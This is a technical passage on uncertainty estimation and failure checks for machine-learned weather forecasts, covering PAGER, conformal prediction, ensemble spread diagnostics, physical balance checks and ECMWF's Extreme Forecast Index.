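An earlier method, *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023), combines uncertainty with a check against known outcomes. It distinguishes three kinds of input. In-distribution inputs resemble the training data. Out-of-support inputs come from the same space but fall in a gap in the training data or combine familiar features in a new way. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different space. A day with a strong wind and a weak pressure slope would be out of support, and a field in the wrong units would be out of distribution.

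PAGER relies on a training method called anchoring. The network receives a randomly chosen training case $r$, called the anchor, and the difference $x - r$, instead of the input $x$ alone. A weather model trained this way would forecast tomorrow's weather from the weather on some past day and today's difference from it. Repeating the forecast with different anchors gives a range of predictions, and PAGER uses their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

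To check for errors that the uncertainty misses, PAGER reverses the roles. Today becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict what followed a past day, which is on record. If $y_r$ is the known outcome for training case $r$, the nonconformity score is the largest error,

$$S(x) = \max_r \left|\,y_r - F([x,\; r-x])\,\right|,$$

where $F$ is the network. In practice, about 100 random training cases are enough. A slower version measures how far the input would have to move before the network got the known outcomes right.

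PAGER sorts both scores into a low quarter, a middle half and a high quarter, then combines them into four levels of risk:

| Uncertainty | Low or middle nonconformity | High nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Middle | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

The boundaries depend on the batch of new cases. A quarter of any batch counts as highly uncertain, even if every prediction in it is good. A forecast centre would have to replace these boundaries with fixed ones set from past forecasts.

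Thiagarajan and colleagues ran one set of tests much like the hurricane experiment with FourCastNet. They trained networks without the highest 30% of target values and then tested them on the full range. The main measure was the share of cases in the two groups rated safest whose errors were among the largest fifth. Random grouping would give about 20%. On a drug dataset with 32,000 input features, the share was 6.7% for PAGER and 19.2% for DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the first one's error. With some additional verified data, the shares fell to 3.9% and 13.0%. Forecast centres have plenty of such data, so the second comparison is more relevant to them.

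Combining the scores also helped when the task was to estimate how far an image had been rotated. With uncertainty or nonconformity alone, about 13% of the cases in the two safest groups had large errors, compared with 10% with both. The share of harmless cases in the two riskier groups fell more, from about 13% to 5%.

The answer in all these tasks is a single number. A weather version would need a way to combine errors over many variables and places, and the largest error on a global map would often come from an unrelated storm. Anchoring also changes how the network trains, but a centre could keep most of an existing model and retrain only its last part, which worked about as well in the rotation test.

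Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, where PAGER originated, is beginning to use it in physics simulations. A network replaces a slow part of the calculation, and when PAGER flags a failure, the simulation runs the original physics code for that time step. This is easier than issuing a weather warning, because the correct calculation is available immediately.

A newer method, EPICSCORE (*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, 2025), gives the user a margin of error instead of a risk level. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin that should contain, say, 90% of new outcomes. EPICSCORE uses some of the verified cases to learn how the size of the error depends on the input and how uncertain that relation is, then sets the margin from the remaining cases. The margin is wider where there are few similar cases.

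Users can easily compare a margin in degrees or metres per second with their own tolerance, but not a log-likelihood. However, the 90% guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the verified ones, a limit Thiagarajan and colleagues note for conformal methods generally. Even the wider margin has no guarantee in weather unlike any in the verified record.

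## Ensemble spread and other uncertainty estimates as a warning

Users can treat a wide ensemble spread as a warning not to rely on any single value. The warning is missing when the members lie close together and the outcome falls far outside them. How often this happens depends on which sources of uncertainty the ensemble includes.

### Chaos and lack of knowledge

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) distinguish two sources of uncertainty in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that a model cannot reduce, given its input, and in weather it comes mainly from chaos. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, due to limited training data and imperfect learning. If a network's training data included no category 5 hurricanes, for example, uncertainty about the strength of the next one is largely epistemic.

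| How the members differ | What they sample | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Altered starting states | Errors in the analysis, amplified by chaos | IFS ensemble, AIFS ENS |
| Random noise in a generative network | Different outcomes from the same starting state | GenCast, AIFS ENS, FGN |
| Separately trained networks | Part of the uncertainty about the model | FGN |

Errors in the analysis are a borderline case. Better observations would reduce them, but the forecast model can't, so they are aleatoric with respect to the model.

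FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, consists of four networks trained from different random weights. Each network produces 14 of the 56 ensemble members, and members from the same network differ because each receives 32 new random numbers at every step. Other ensembles represent fewer sources of uncertainty. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) turns the deterministic model Aurora into a generative one but deliberately does not represent errors in the analysis, so its ensemble cannot directly widen when the analysis is unusually poor.

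With several networks, the total variance splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)]}_{\text{within networks}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid M])}_{\text{between networks}},$$

where $M$ is the network. Suppose each of four networks gives a spread of 2 K, and their average forecasts are 9, 10, 10 and 11 °C. The variance is 4 K² within networks and 0.5 K² between them. If the averages were 6, 9, 11 and 14 °C, the second part would be 8.5 K², a sign that the training data did not settle the answer.

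Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) applied the same split to Aardvark, a model that forecasts directly from observations, in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They added noise to the part of the model that turns observations into a starting state, and randomly switched off connections in the part that makes the forecast. They then withheld the most influential data, which come from the satellite instrument IASI. The variance attributed to the observations rose by 66 to 84% on days 1 to 4. But that variance was only 13% of the total on day 1, so the total changed by only −3 to +4%, and a user watching the total spread would not have known that the IASI data were missing.

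### The spread-skill ratio

The usual test of an ensemble compares its spread with its error. For *n* members with mean $\bar x_t$ and variance $s_t^2$ on day *t*, and outcome $y_t$, the spread-skill ratio is

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } s_t^2}{\text{average of } (\bar x_t-y_t)^2}}.$$

The factor $(n+1)/n$ accounts for sampling error in the mean of a small ensemble. If the outcome behaves like one more member, the ratio is close to 1 over many forecasts. A ratio below 1 usually means that the ensemble is too narrow, though a constant bias also lowers the ratio.

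*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) notes that operational ensembles are often too narrow. In *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), a rain model that forecasts radar images has a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.43, so its typical error is more than twice its spread. Global models do better. The Aardvark ensemble's ratio was 1.03 on day 1 and 0.93 on day 10. In the 207 forecasts of wind about 5.5 km up examined in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), AIFS ENS had too much spread early on, but after about day 10 its ratio was closer to 1 than those of the IFS ensemble and a hybrid.

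A ratio near 1 does not show that the spread is large on the days that fail. Take ten forecasts, eight with an error of 1 K and two with an error of 4 K, and three 50-member ensembles that share these errors but differ in spread:

| | Six good days | Two other good days | Two bad days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 K | 1 K | 4 K | |
| Spread of ensemble A | 2 K | 2 K | 2 K | 1.01 |
| Spread of ensemble B | 1 K | 1 K | 4 K | 1.01 |
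| Spread of ensemble C | 1 K | 4 K | 1 K | 1.01 |

Only B gives a useful warning. A's spread is the same every day, and C's is narrowest when its errors are largest. Sorting the forecasts by spread shows the difference. C's two widest forecasts have errors of 1 K, while its eight narrow ones have an RMSE of 2.2 K. This check needs many forecasts, because even in a perfect ensemble a wide spread sometimes comes with a small error.

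Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe a less obvious way to get the right ratio for the wrong reason. Let $\sigma_y^2$ be the variance of the weather over many days and $\sigma_x^2$ that of a single member. Let $C_{xx}$ be the covariance between two members and $C_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the weather. For a large ensemble without bias,

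$$\text{average } s^2 - \text{average squared error} = (\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2) - 2\,(C_{xx}-C_{xy}).$$

Both brackets are zero for a reliable ensemble, but nonzero brackets can also cancel. Suppose actual temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 K and the members have one of 4 K, with $C_{xx}=10$ and $C_{xy}=14.5$ K². The brackets contribute −9 and +9, so the spread and the RMSE are both 2.4 K. If the quantities are normally distributed, the actual temperature departs from normal 1.45 times as far as the ensemble mean, on average, so when the ensemble mean is 6 K above normal, the temperature averages 8.7 K above normal. The ensemble therefore underestimates heatwaves on average, even though its ratio of spread to RMSE is 1.

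Dirkson and Buehner show that this kind of cancellation is plausible in operational forecasts. They recommend checking the average, the variance and the correlations separately. They also warn that adjusting the spread until the ratio reaches 1 can make a centre's forecasts worse.

### How often the outcome should exceed every member

A second common test counts how often the outcome lies above the whole ensemble. If the outcome and the 50 members are exchangeable, meaning swapping them would not change their joint probabilities, the outcome is equally likely to take any of 51 ranks, so it should be the highest about 2% of the time.

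This test can mislead in the same way as the ratio. In the 5 K example, the outcome exceeds all 50 members on 2% of all days, as it should, but on about 11% of days when the ensemble mean is 6 K above normal.

The 2% benchmark also fails if someone selects the days by their outcome. Consider an ensemble made of 50 random past temperatures for the date. It has no skill but is perfectly calibrated. An outcome warmer than a share *u* of all temperatures for that date exceeds all 50 members with probability $u^{50}$. On the hottest 5% of days, the average probability is

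$$\frac{1}{0.05}\int_{0.95}^{1}u^{50}\,du \approx 0.36.$$

So the outcome lies above every member on 36% of those days, even though the ensemble is well calibrated. Selecting days with hot outcomes keeps most of the days on which the outcome exceeded every member and discards most of the others. The shares of record heat that exceeded every member therefore can't be compared with 2%. For a fair test, evaluators have to select days by something known beforehand, such as the season or the starting state.

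### Tiny errors that barely grow

An ensemble made from altered starting states relies on the model to amplify the differences between them. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested this with perturbations of decreasing size. In two physics-based models, the smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This is the strict form of the butterfly effect, in which each further reduction in the starting error adds less forecast time. In the machine-learned models, differences grew at the same rate whatever their size. A perturbation a thousand times smaller therefore gives a spread about a thousand times smaller for days, and the ensemble greatly understates the forecast's uncertainty.

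The two kinds of model behaved similarly with large perturbations, so the missing growth matters less for an ensemble that starts from realistic analysis errors than for one that starts from tiny differences.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that lack small, fast motions. They tested this idea on a version of Lorenz 96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss but different amounts of detail in the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long time steps missed the rapid growth. Those trained on the full detail reproduced something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Since the loss was the same for all 12, averaging over possible outcomes is probably not the main cause.

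The four published versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps amplified tiny perturbations slowly and stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps amplified them quickly and was skilful for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the toy model provides, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so adds its own errors more often. The one-hour version also produced small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains.

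Generative models can get their spread from noise instead. In the one case Chen and colleagues examined, GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 had about as much spread as the IFS ensemble from the first step at wavelengths near 400 km. At 4,000 km and above, their spread kept pace with the IFS ensemble's after about 12 hours. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the IFS ensemble's variance at 400 km and never caught up. Training can set the amount of noise so that the spread is right on average, but the spread may still not rise enough before an unusually unpredictable day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open what the missing growth means for probabilistic forecasts.

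### The right amount of spread in the wrong pattern

An ensemble's spread can be about right at individual grid points but wrong for the average over a region. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) made ensembles from deterministic models by randomly altering their weights. On day 10, the ratios of spread to error at single grid points were between 0.94 and 1.11. For the average over the whole map, the ratio was 3.2 for GraphCast, 2.5 for AIFS, 1.6 for Aurora and 0.66 for SFNO. In the ensembles that were too wide, each member had a nearly constant offset over the map, which does not average out over a large area as local differences do.

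Two studies tested whether ensemble members differ from one another in the places where the ensemble mean is wrong. The researchers mapped the error, which is the outcome minus the ensemble mean, and each member's departure from that mean. They then calculated how much of the error map a weighted sum of the departure maps could reproduce. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and its square is the share of the squared error that the weighted sum can reproduce. For comparison, they built artificial ensembles with the same amount of variation at each scale but in random places.

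In *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, Bonte and Vannitsem (2026) did this for 100 forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface from the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS. At long lead times, both ensembles scored about 0.7, against 0.45 for random patterns, which means they covered about half the squared error and the random patterns about a fifth. At the start of the forecast, they scored 0.38 against 0.35, so the members gave almost no information about where the analysis was wrong.

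A score below 1 doesn't by itself indicate a fault, because the map has 129,600 independent directions and 50 members can vary in only 49. Within the directions they covered, both ensembles divided their spread in roughly the right proportions. AIFS ENS starts from the IFS ensemble's perturbations, so the test doesn't show how well it would perform without them.

The result was worse for rain over the next hour or two. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested the generative model LDCast on 20 rain events in Belgium. At scales above 5 km, its spread was a fair estimate of the size of the error, but its members did no better than random patterns at covering the error map. A forecaster could use LDCast to judge how uncertain the rain was, but not where the forecast was likely to miss. STEPS, an older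 method without a neural network, had the same weakness, so generative modelling is not the cause. LDCast had also been trained on another region and was not retrained for Belgium.

Users who need forecasts for several places at once depend on how the weather in those places is correlated. Suppose two ports each have a 10% chance of flooding. The chance that both flood is 1% if the floods are independent and 10% if they always occur together. A score computed one port at a time, such as the CRPS, is the same in both cases.

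Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. Its 500-member ensembles had a better CRPS than random draws from past years at every station. But they did worse than the random draws at every lead time on the variogram score, which compares the forecast differences between pairs of stations with the observed differences.

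Howard and Barnes trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data from another version of Lorenz 96. At the equivalent of five and ten days ahead, skill was lower by the variogram score than by the CRPS for every amount of training data. When the ensembles' spreads were matched at five days, variogram skill was 91% of CRPS skill for an ensemble that used the true equations, 75% for the diffusion model, and between 42 and 58% for a deterministic network started from perturbed states.

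These are small networks and an idealised system, and the sea-level forecasts reach much further ahead than a ten-day weather forecast. The size of the gap may be quite different for GenCast or AIFS ENS.

### When all the members agree

Members that share a fault can agree closely and all be wrong. Write each member's error as a part common to all plus a part of its own. The spread measures only the individual parts, and averaging many members removes only those. If the common part makes up a share $\rho$ of a typical member's squared error, then for a large ensemble

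$$\mathrm{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

Even in a perfect ensemble, the members' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, because they are all measured against the same unpredictable outcome. The ratio of spread to error is 0.82 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 0.33 at $\rho = 0.9$. Adding members of the same kind doesn't change these figures.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten machine-learned models of different designs from 30 start dates. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, they estimated the shared part of the error at about 0.50 on day 1 and about 0.60 on day 5. If their measure corresponds to $\rho$, an ensemble of the ten models would be somewhat overconfident, but not disastrously so. The models' common training data can't explain all of the shared error, since all ten also started from the same ERA5 states and were forecasting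 the same chaotic atmosphere.

An average over ordinary dates also gives little information about the rare days when $\rho$ is close to 1. Separately trained networks differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They therefore sample the uncertainty from training, but not the uncertainty from gaps in the data. Hurricane Lee fell in such a gap for the five networks trained without strong storms. FGN's four networks all learned from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are too weak, so the differences between them can't reveal that bias.

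### Networks that output their own uncertainty

A single network can also learn to give an uncertainty along with its forecast. Instead of one temperature, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\ln\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A small $\sigma$ increases the penalty for any error, while a large one raises the first term. For a group of similar cases with a mean squared error of 4 K², the best value is $\sigma = 2$ K. The network thus learns how large its errors usually are for each kind of input, and it can estimate this in a single run.

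This $\sigma$ mainly reflects the aleatoric part. For an input unlike the training data, training provides no errors from similar cases, so the network extrapolates $\sigma$ just as it extrapolates the forecast. It may then give 2 K for a forecast that is off by 10 K. Uncertainty estimates can also be too small for familiar inputs. The Aardvark ensemble's learned observation noise varies with the input, but at the starting time its spread was only 0.60 of the error on average.

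Weather services often apply a related method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), after the forecast. EMOS fits a distribution, such as a normal one, whose mean and variance depend on those of the ensemble. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) found that EMOS generally improved the calibration of GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM. But EMOS does not guarantee calibration, and it relies on the chosen type of distribution.

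### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, on which EPICSCORE builds, does not assume any particular distribution of errors. In the basic version, a centre collects the absolute errors of *n* past forecasts that played no part in training. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, it sorts the errors and takes as its margin the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

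where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest. If that is 3 K, a forecast of 20 °C becomes a range of 17 to 23 °C.

The range is guaranteed to contain the outcome with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The reasoning is the same as for the 2% benchmark. If the new error is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the forecast model is poor, but the margin is then wide.

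Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the errors are normally distributed and an upgrade to the analysis makes them 50% larger, a margin with a stated coverage of 90% will contain the outcome only 73% of the time. Seasons and persistent weather also violate the assumption, though usually less abruptly.

Adaptive versions keep correcting the margin. Asch and colleagues take the range between an ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and add a padding *c* at each end. For forecasts $\tau$ days ahead, the padding changes once the outcome of the forecast from day *t* is known,

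$$c_{t+\tau} = c_{t+\tau-1} + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the range by $0.9\,\eta$ at each end and a success narrows it by $0.1\,\eta$. Adding up the changes over *T* forecasts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{c_{T+\tau}-c_{\tau}}{\eta\,T}.$$

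If the padding stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero and the miss rate approaches 10%. This result doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even if the weather or the model changes.

The method restores coverage only as a long-run average, so it doesn't guarantee protection on a given day. A forecaster could meet the same guarantee with an infinitely wide range on nine days and a range of impossible temperatures on the tenth. The correction also comes late. Suppose a heatwave begins, the forecasts look five days ahead and $\eta$ is 0.5 K. The first miss can affect only forecasts issued from then on, so the first five hot days all get the old range. Five misses then add 2.25 K of padding at each end, which takes 45 successful forecasts to remove.

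Asch and colleagues applied a version of this method to temperature and rainfall forecasts for 2022 to 2024. The raw ranges were mostly too narrow. Correction brought average coverage to within one percentage point of the target in days and to within a tenth of a point after about a month. The CRPS hardly changed, as one would expect from a correction that adjusts the usual width of the range but adds no information about which of tomorrow's forecasts will fail.

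Coverage was worse on days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. The correction improved coverage on those days for temperature but only marginally for rain, and its guarantee does not apply to days selected by their outcome. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a forecast that always gave the 5th to 95th percentile range of past weather would have 90% coverage overall but 0% on those days. The method also treats each place and variable separately, so it can't correct joint probabilities, such as the chance that two ports flood at the same time.

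## Checking a forecast against physics, climatology and other forecasts

A forecast centre can also check the finished forecast without knowing how the model works or what data it was trained on. It can test whether the forecast obeys physical laws, measure how far it departs from the model's usual weather, and see whether other forecasts agree with it.

### Three types of realism

*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) separates three meanings of "realistic". Functional realism means that a forecast is close to what happened on a given occasion. Structural realism means that forecasts have the same statistics as observations, such as average and variability. Physical realism means that a forecast is compatible with the laws of physics and other knowledge about the Earth. Only physical realism can be tested without observations, so a centre can check it before the weather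 happens. Ben-Bouallègue proposes such tests, known as falsification, alongside verification.

A forecast identical to the observations would be realistic in all three senses, but physical realism doesn't guarantee the other two. Physics-based models follow the equations of motion and still miss storms. Checking a forecast against physics can therefore show that it is impossible, but a forecast that passes can still be wrong. The paper is conceptual and includes no model tests. It also leaves open whether physical realism can be quantified, so a forecasting centre has to choose its own checks and limits.

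### Wind and pressure

The geostrophic check compares the forecast wind with the wind that the slope of a pressure surface implies. If *u* is the eastward wind, *v* the northward wind and *Z* the height of the surface, then

$$u_g = -\frac{g}{f}\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta y}, \qquad v_g = \frac{g}{f}\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta x}, \qquad r = \sqrt{(u-u_g)^2+(v-v_g)^2},$$

where *r* is the residual.

At 50°N, *f* is 0.000112 per second. Suppose that 250 km from a point at this latitude, the height of the 500 hPa surface is 5,440 m to the north, 5,560 m to the south, 5,490 m to the west and 5,510 m to the east. The geostrophic wind at the point is then 21.1 m/s eastward and 3.5 m/s northward. A forecast wind of 18 m/s eastward and 5 m/s northward has a residual of 3.4 m/s, or 16% of the geostrophic speed. A forecast wind of 10 m/s eastward and 2 m/s northward has a residual of 11.2 m/s, or 52%.

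Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) provide a sensible reference level in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They divided the average residual by the average geostrophic speed, leaving out the tropics. At 500 hPa, for features larger than about 1,000 km, the ratio was about 0.2 or less in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. All three were about as balanced as ERA5 smoothed to the same resolution. These were single-step forecasts of at most 24 hours, so they don't show whether balance lasts through a ten-day roll-out.

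Kasteleyn and colleagues tracked the residual for ten days in forecasts from 2020. They subtracted ERA5's own residual, because the real atmosphere is never exactly in balance. By day ten, the excess was 0.2 m/s for HRES, 1.8 m/s for Pangu-Weather, 2.1 m/s for GraphCast and 28.8 m/s for FuXi. FuXi's excess would have justified an alarm on its wind and pressure, but the others stayed close to normal. A monitor should also track the ratio through each forecast. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) did this for 30 days with two versions of a model and found the ratio less stable in one, even though that version's forecasts were generally in balance.

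The check is more sensitive to height errors when it measures the slope over a shorter distance. In the example, a 1 m error in the height difference changes the geostrophic wind by 0.2 m/s. On a 2.5 km grid, with the slope taken over 5 km, the same error changes it by almost 18 m/s. The check is therefore very sensitive to small-scale noise, which is hard to see on a map of the heights. *FastNet* (2025) shows honeycomb patterns in the geostrophic wind that a machine-learned model produced for Storm Ciarán.

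### Real storms out of balance

Air moving around a tight low has to keep turning, and part of the pressure force goes into turning it. At a distance *R* from the centre, the wind speed *V* then follows the gradient wind balance,

$$\frac{V^2}{R} + fV = f V_g,$$

where $V_g$ is the geostrophic speed. At 50°N, 300 km from the centre, a pressure slope that implies a geostrophic wind of 40 m/s goes with a real wind of only 23.5 m/s. The residual is 16.5 m/s, and a geostrophic alarm would be false. Friction near the ground, rapid changes at fronts and the weak effect of rotation near the equator also break the balance.

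One remedy is to skip places where the flow curves or accelerates strongly. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, keep only points where the Rossby number, the ratio of this acceleration to the effect of the Earth's rotation, is below 0.1. It is 0.7 in the example, so the filter prevents the false alarm, but it also removes the core of the storm, where users most need a warning.

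Pasquini and colleagues studied Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. They compared Bris, a machine-learned model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe, with the physics-based regional model MEPS. Bris had the lower RMSE for wind near the ground and at 500 hPa. Yet even at the points that passed the filter, its winds were much further from geostrophic balance than those of MEPS or the analysis, and the gap grew with lead time. The cause was noise at the smallest scales. Averaging each value over a square about 32 km wide removed the noise and largely restored the balance. An alarm based on geostrophic balance would have detected a real fault in Bris, but it would have been a poor guide to which model forecast the wind better.

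In the core of the storm, by contrast, Bris's 30-hour forecast had largely consistent wind and pressure but underestimated the strong winds south of the centre by at least 10 m/s. Its departures from gradient wind balance were mostly within 5 m/s, while those in the analysis reached about 15 m/s. The departures were small partly because the method first fitted a smooth surface to the heights. But Bris's winds and pressure gradients also weakened together as lead time increased, so a balance check would have passed a storm that was much too weak.

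### Temperature, air mass and energy

Hydrostatic balance links temperature to the thickness of a layer of air. Warm air takes up more room, so the geopotential $\Phi$ (height times gravity) should satisfy

$$\Phi_{500}-\Phi_{850} = R_d\,\bar T_v\,\ln\frac{850}{500},$$

where $R_d$ is 287 J/(kg K) and $\bar T_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for humidity. The residual is the difference between the two sides. At 265 K the layer should be about 4,116 m thick, and each extra degree adds 15.5 m. A forecast that warms the layer by 5 K without thickening it by about 78 m contradicts itself.

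ERA5's residual is again a sensible reference. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute most of it to interpolation between levels and to data assimilation, although strong vertical motion in thunderstorms can also break the balance. By day ten, GraphCast's residual was 19 m²/s² below ERA5's, equivalent to about 2 m of thickness, because smoothing had removed some of the natural irregularity. A monitor should therefore flag unusually low residuals as well as unusually high ones. Garg and colleagues include a related check on thermal wind balance, in which the change of wind with height has to match the horizontal temperature gradient.

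The total mass of dry air should not change during a forecast. A centre can calculate it from surface pressure $p_s$ and the mass of water vapour above each square metre, *W*, as

$$M = \sum_i A_i\left(\frac{p_{s,i}}{g} - W_i\right),$$

where $A_i$ is the area of grid cell *i*. The residual is the trend in *M*, and its reference level is zero. Over ten days, Kasteleyn and colleagues measured a trend of +0.0003% a day for HRES, +0.0023% for Pangu-Weather and −0.0031% for GraphCast. GraphCast's loss lowers the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hPa in ten days. Since GraphCast normally loses air, an alarm for it should respond to a departure from this usual rate.

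No real weather breaks this law, but errors in estimating surface pressure over mountains can cause false alarms. The check can also barely detect local faults. A low that is 20 hPa too shallow over a thousandth of the Earth's surface changes the global average by only 0.02 hPa. Total water and energy do change naturally, so Kasteleyn and colleagues compared the trends in these totals with those in ERA5 for the same days. A forecasting centre can't do that in real time, so it would have to use the normal trend for the season.

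The last physical check divides the wind's kinetic energy by spatial scale. For each wavenumber *k*, the ratio

$$R(k) = \frac{E_{\text{forecast}}(k)}{E_{\text{reference}}(k)}$$

is below 1 if the forecast is too smooth and above 1 if it has too much detail. Kasteleyn and colleagues define the effective resolution as the wavelength at which the ratio falls below one half and stays there for five wavenumbers in a row. These are their values in kilometres, with ERA5 as the reference:

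| Model | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

An effective resolution of 1,100 km would be alarming in a 12-hour GraphCast forecast but is normal on day ten. The centre should therefore compare a forecast's spectrum with the model's usual spectrum for that lead time and season, with some allowance for calm and stormy weeks. For an ensemble, it should check individual members, because noise like GenCast's mostly cancels in the ensemble mean.

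All four checks can run as soon as the forecast is ready, but they can miss errors in the position of weather systems. Shifting every system 10° east would put storms at 50°N about 700 km out of place without changing the geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals or the energy spectrum. The total air mass would also stay the same, apart from small effects of the terrain.

### What ECMWF found in two storms

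*Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared AIFS Single and the unperturbed member of AIFS ENS with the IFS and the analysis for Storm Éowyn in January 2025 and Storm Amy in October 2025. Both machine-learned forecasts captured the tracks and the large-scale shape of the fronts well. But they smoothed sharp gradients, compact centres of rotation and local wind maxima, so the strongest winds were too weak. AIFS ENS was more realistic than AIFS Single but had the same weakness.

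Most of this assessment depends on the later analysis, so it can't serve as a warning. A centre could make the comparison with the IFS in real time, and compute the ratio of ageostrophic wind (the part that departs from geostrophic balance) to geostrophic wind. Karmouche and colleagues, who are still working on this ratio, report systematic differences between machine-learned and physics-based models, especially in active mid-latitude weather, but don't propose an alarm threshold.

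They also sorted forecasts by large-scale weather pattern. AIFS forecast near-ground temperatures well during persistent winter high-pressure systems, when physics-based forecasts have long-standing biases. Sorting by the forecast pattern instead of the observed one would let users know in advance how large errors usually are in such weather.

### How unusual the forecast is

ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) compares an ensemble with the model climate, a collection of forecasts that the same model made for the same place and time of year in the past. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) gives a formula that can be written as

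$$\mathrm{EFI} = \frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^1 \frac{c-S(c)}{\sqrt{c-c^2}}\,dc,$$

where $S(c)$ is the share of members below the value that a share *c* of the model climate falls below. The denominator gives extra weight to the tails. ECMWF added it because the original version responded too strongly to shifts in the middle of the distribution, as Zsótér (2006), in *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting*, explains.

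The integral simplifies to an average over the members. If member *j* is higher than a share $q_j$ of the model climate, then

$$\mathrm{EFI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{4}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{q_j} - 1\right).$$

A member at the median contributes 0, one at the 90th percentile 0.59, one at the 99th 0.87 and one at the maximum 1. In Zsótér's example, 60% of members are at the maximum and 40% at the median, so the index is 0.6. According to ECMWF's user guide *Extreme forecast index*, a magnitude of 0.5 to 0.8 indicates that unusual weather is likely, and a magnitude above 0.8 indicates that very unusual or extreme weather is likely.

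The formula contains no observation and no estimate of error. If every member predicts a temperature at the 99th percentile and that temperature occurs, the index is 0.87 although the forecast was perfect. If every member predicts a wind at the 60th percentile and a record storm arrives, the index is 0.13, because it depends on the same members that missed the storm. ECMWF states that the index assumes unusual forecasts go with unusual real weather, an assumption that a silent failure can violate.

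The index can also be high when the event does not happen. *Prediction of Hot and cold extremes* (Magnusson, 2026) lists seven real temperature extremes in the year to May 2026 and one false alarm, a cold spell forecast for 24–26 January.

A larger ensemble only partly solves the problem of missed events. In the summer of 2023, the IFS ensemble missed observed high temperatures ten times as often as a very large machine-learned ensemble of similar skill, according to *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026). Some of that difference comes from having more members. But if 1% of members reach the climate maximum and the rest are at the median, the index is only 0.01, so a user would have to look at the most extreme members directly.

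The index also can't distinguish a storm that matches the climate maximum from one far beyond it. ECMWF provides the Shift of Tails for this purpose, though it too depends entirely on what the ensemble members predict. It measures how far the ensemble's 90th percentile lies beyond the climate's 99th, divided by the gap between the climate's 90th and 99th percentiles. If the climate's 90th and 99th percentiles for rain are 20 and 40 mm, and the ensemble's 90th is 60 mm, the result is (60 − 40)/(40 − 20) = 1.

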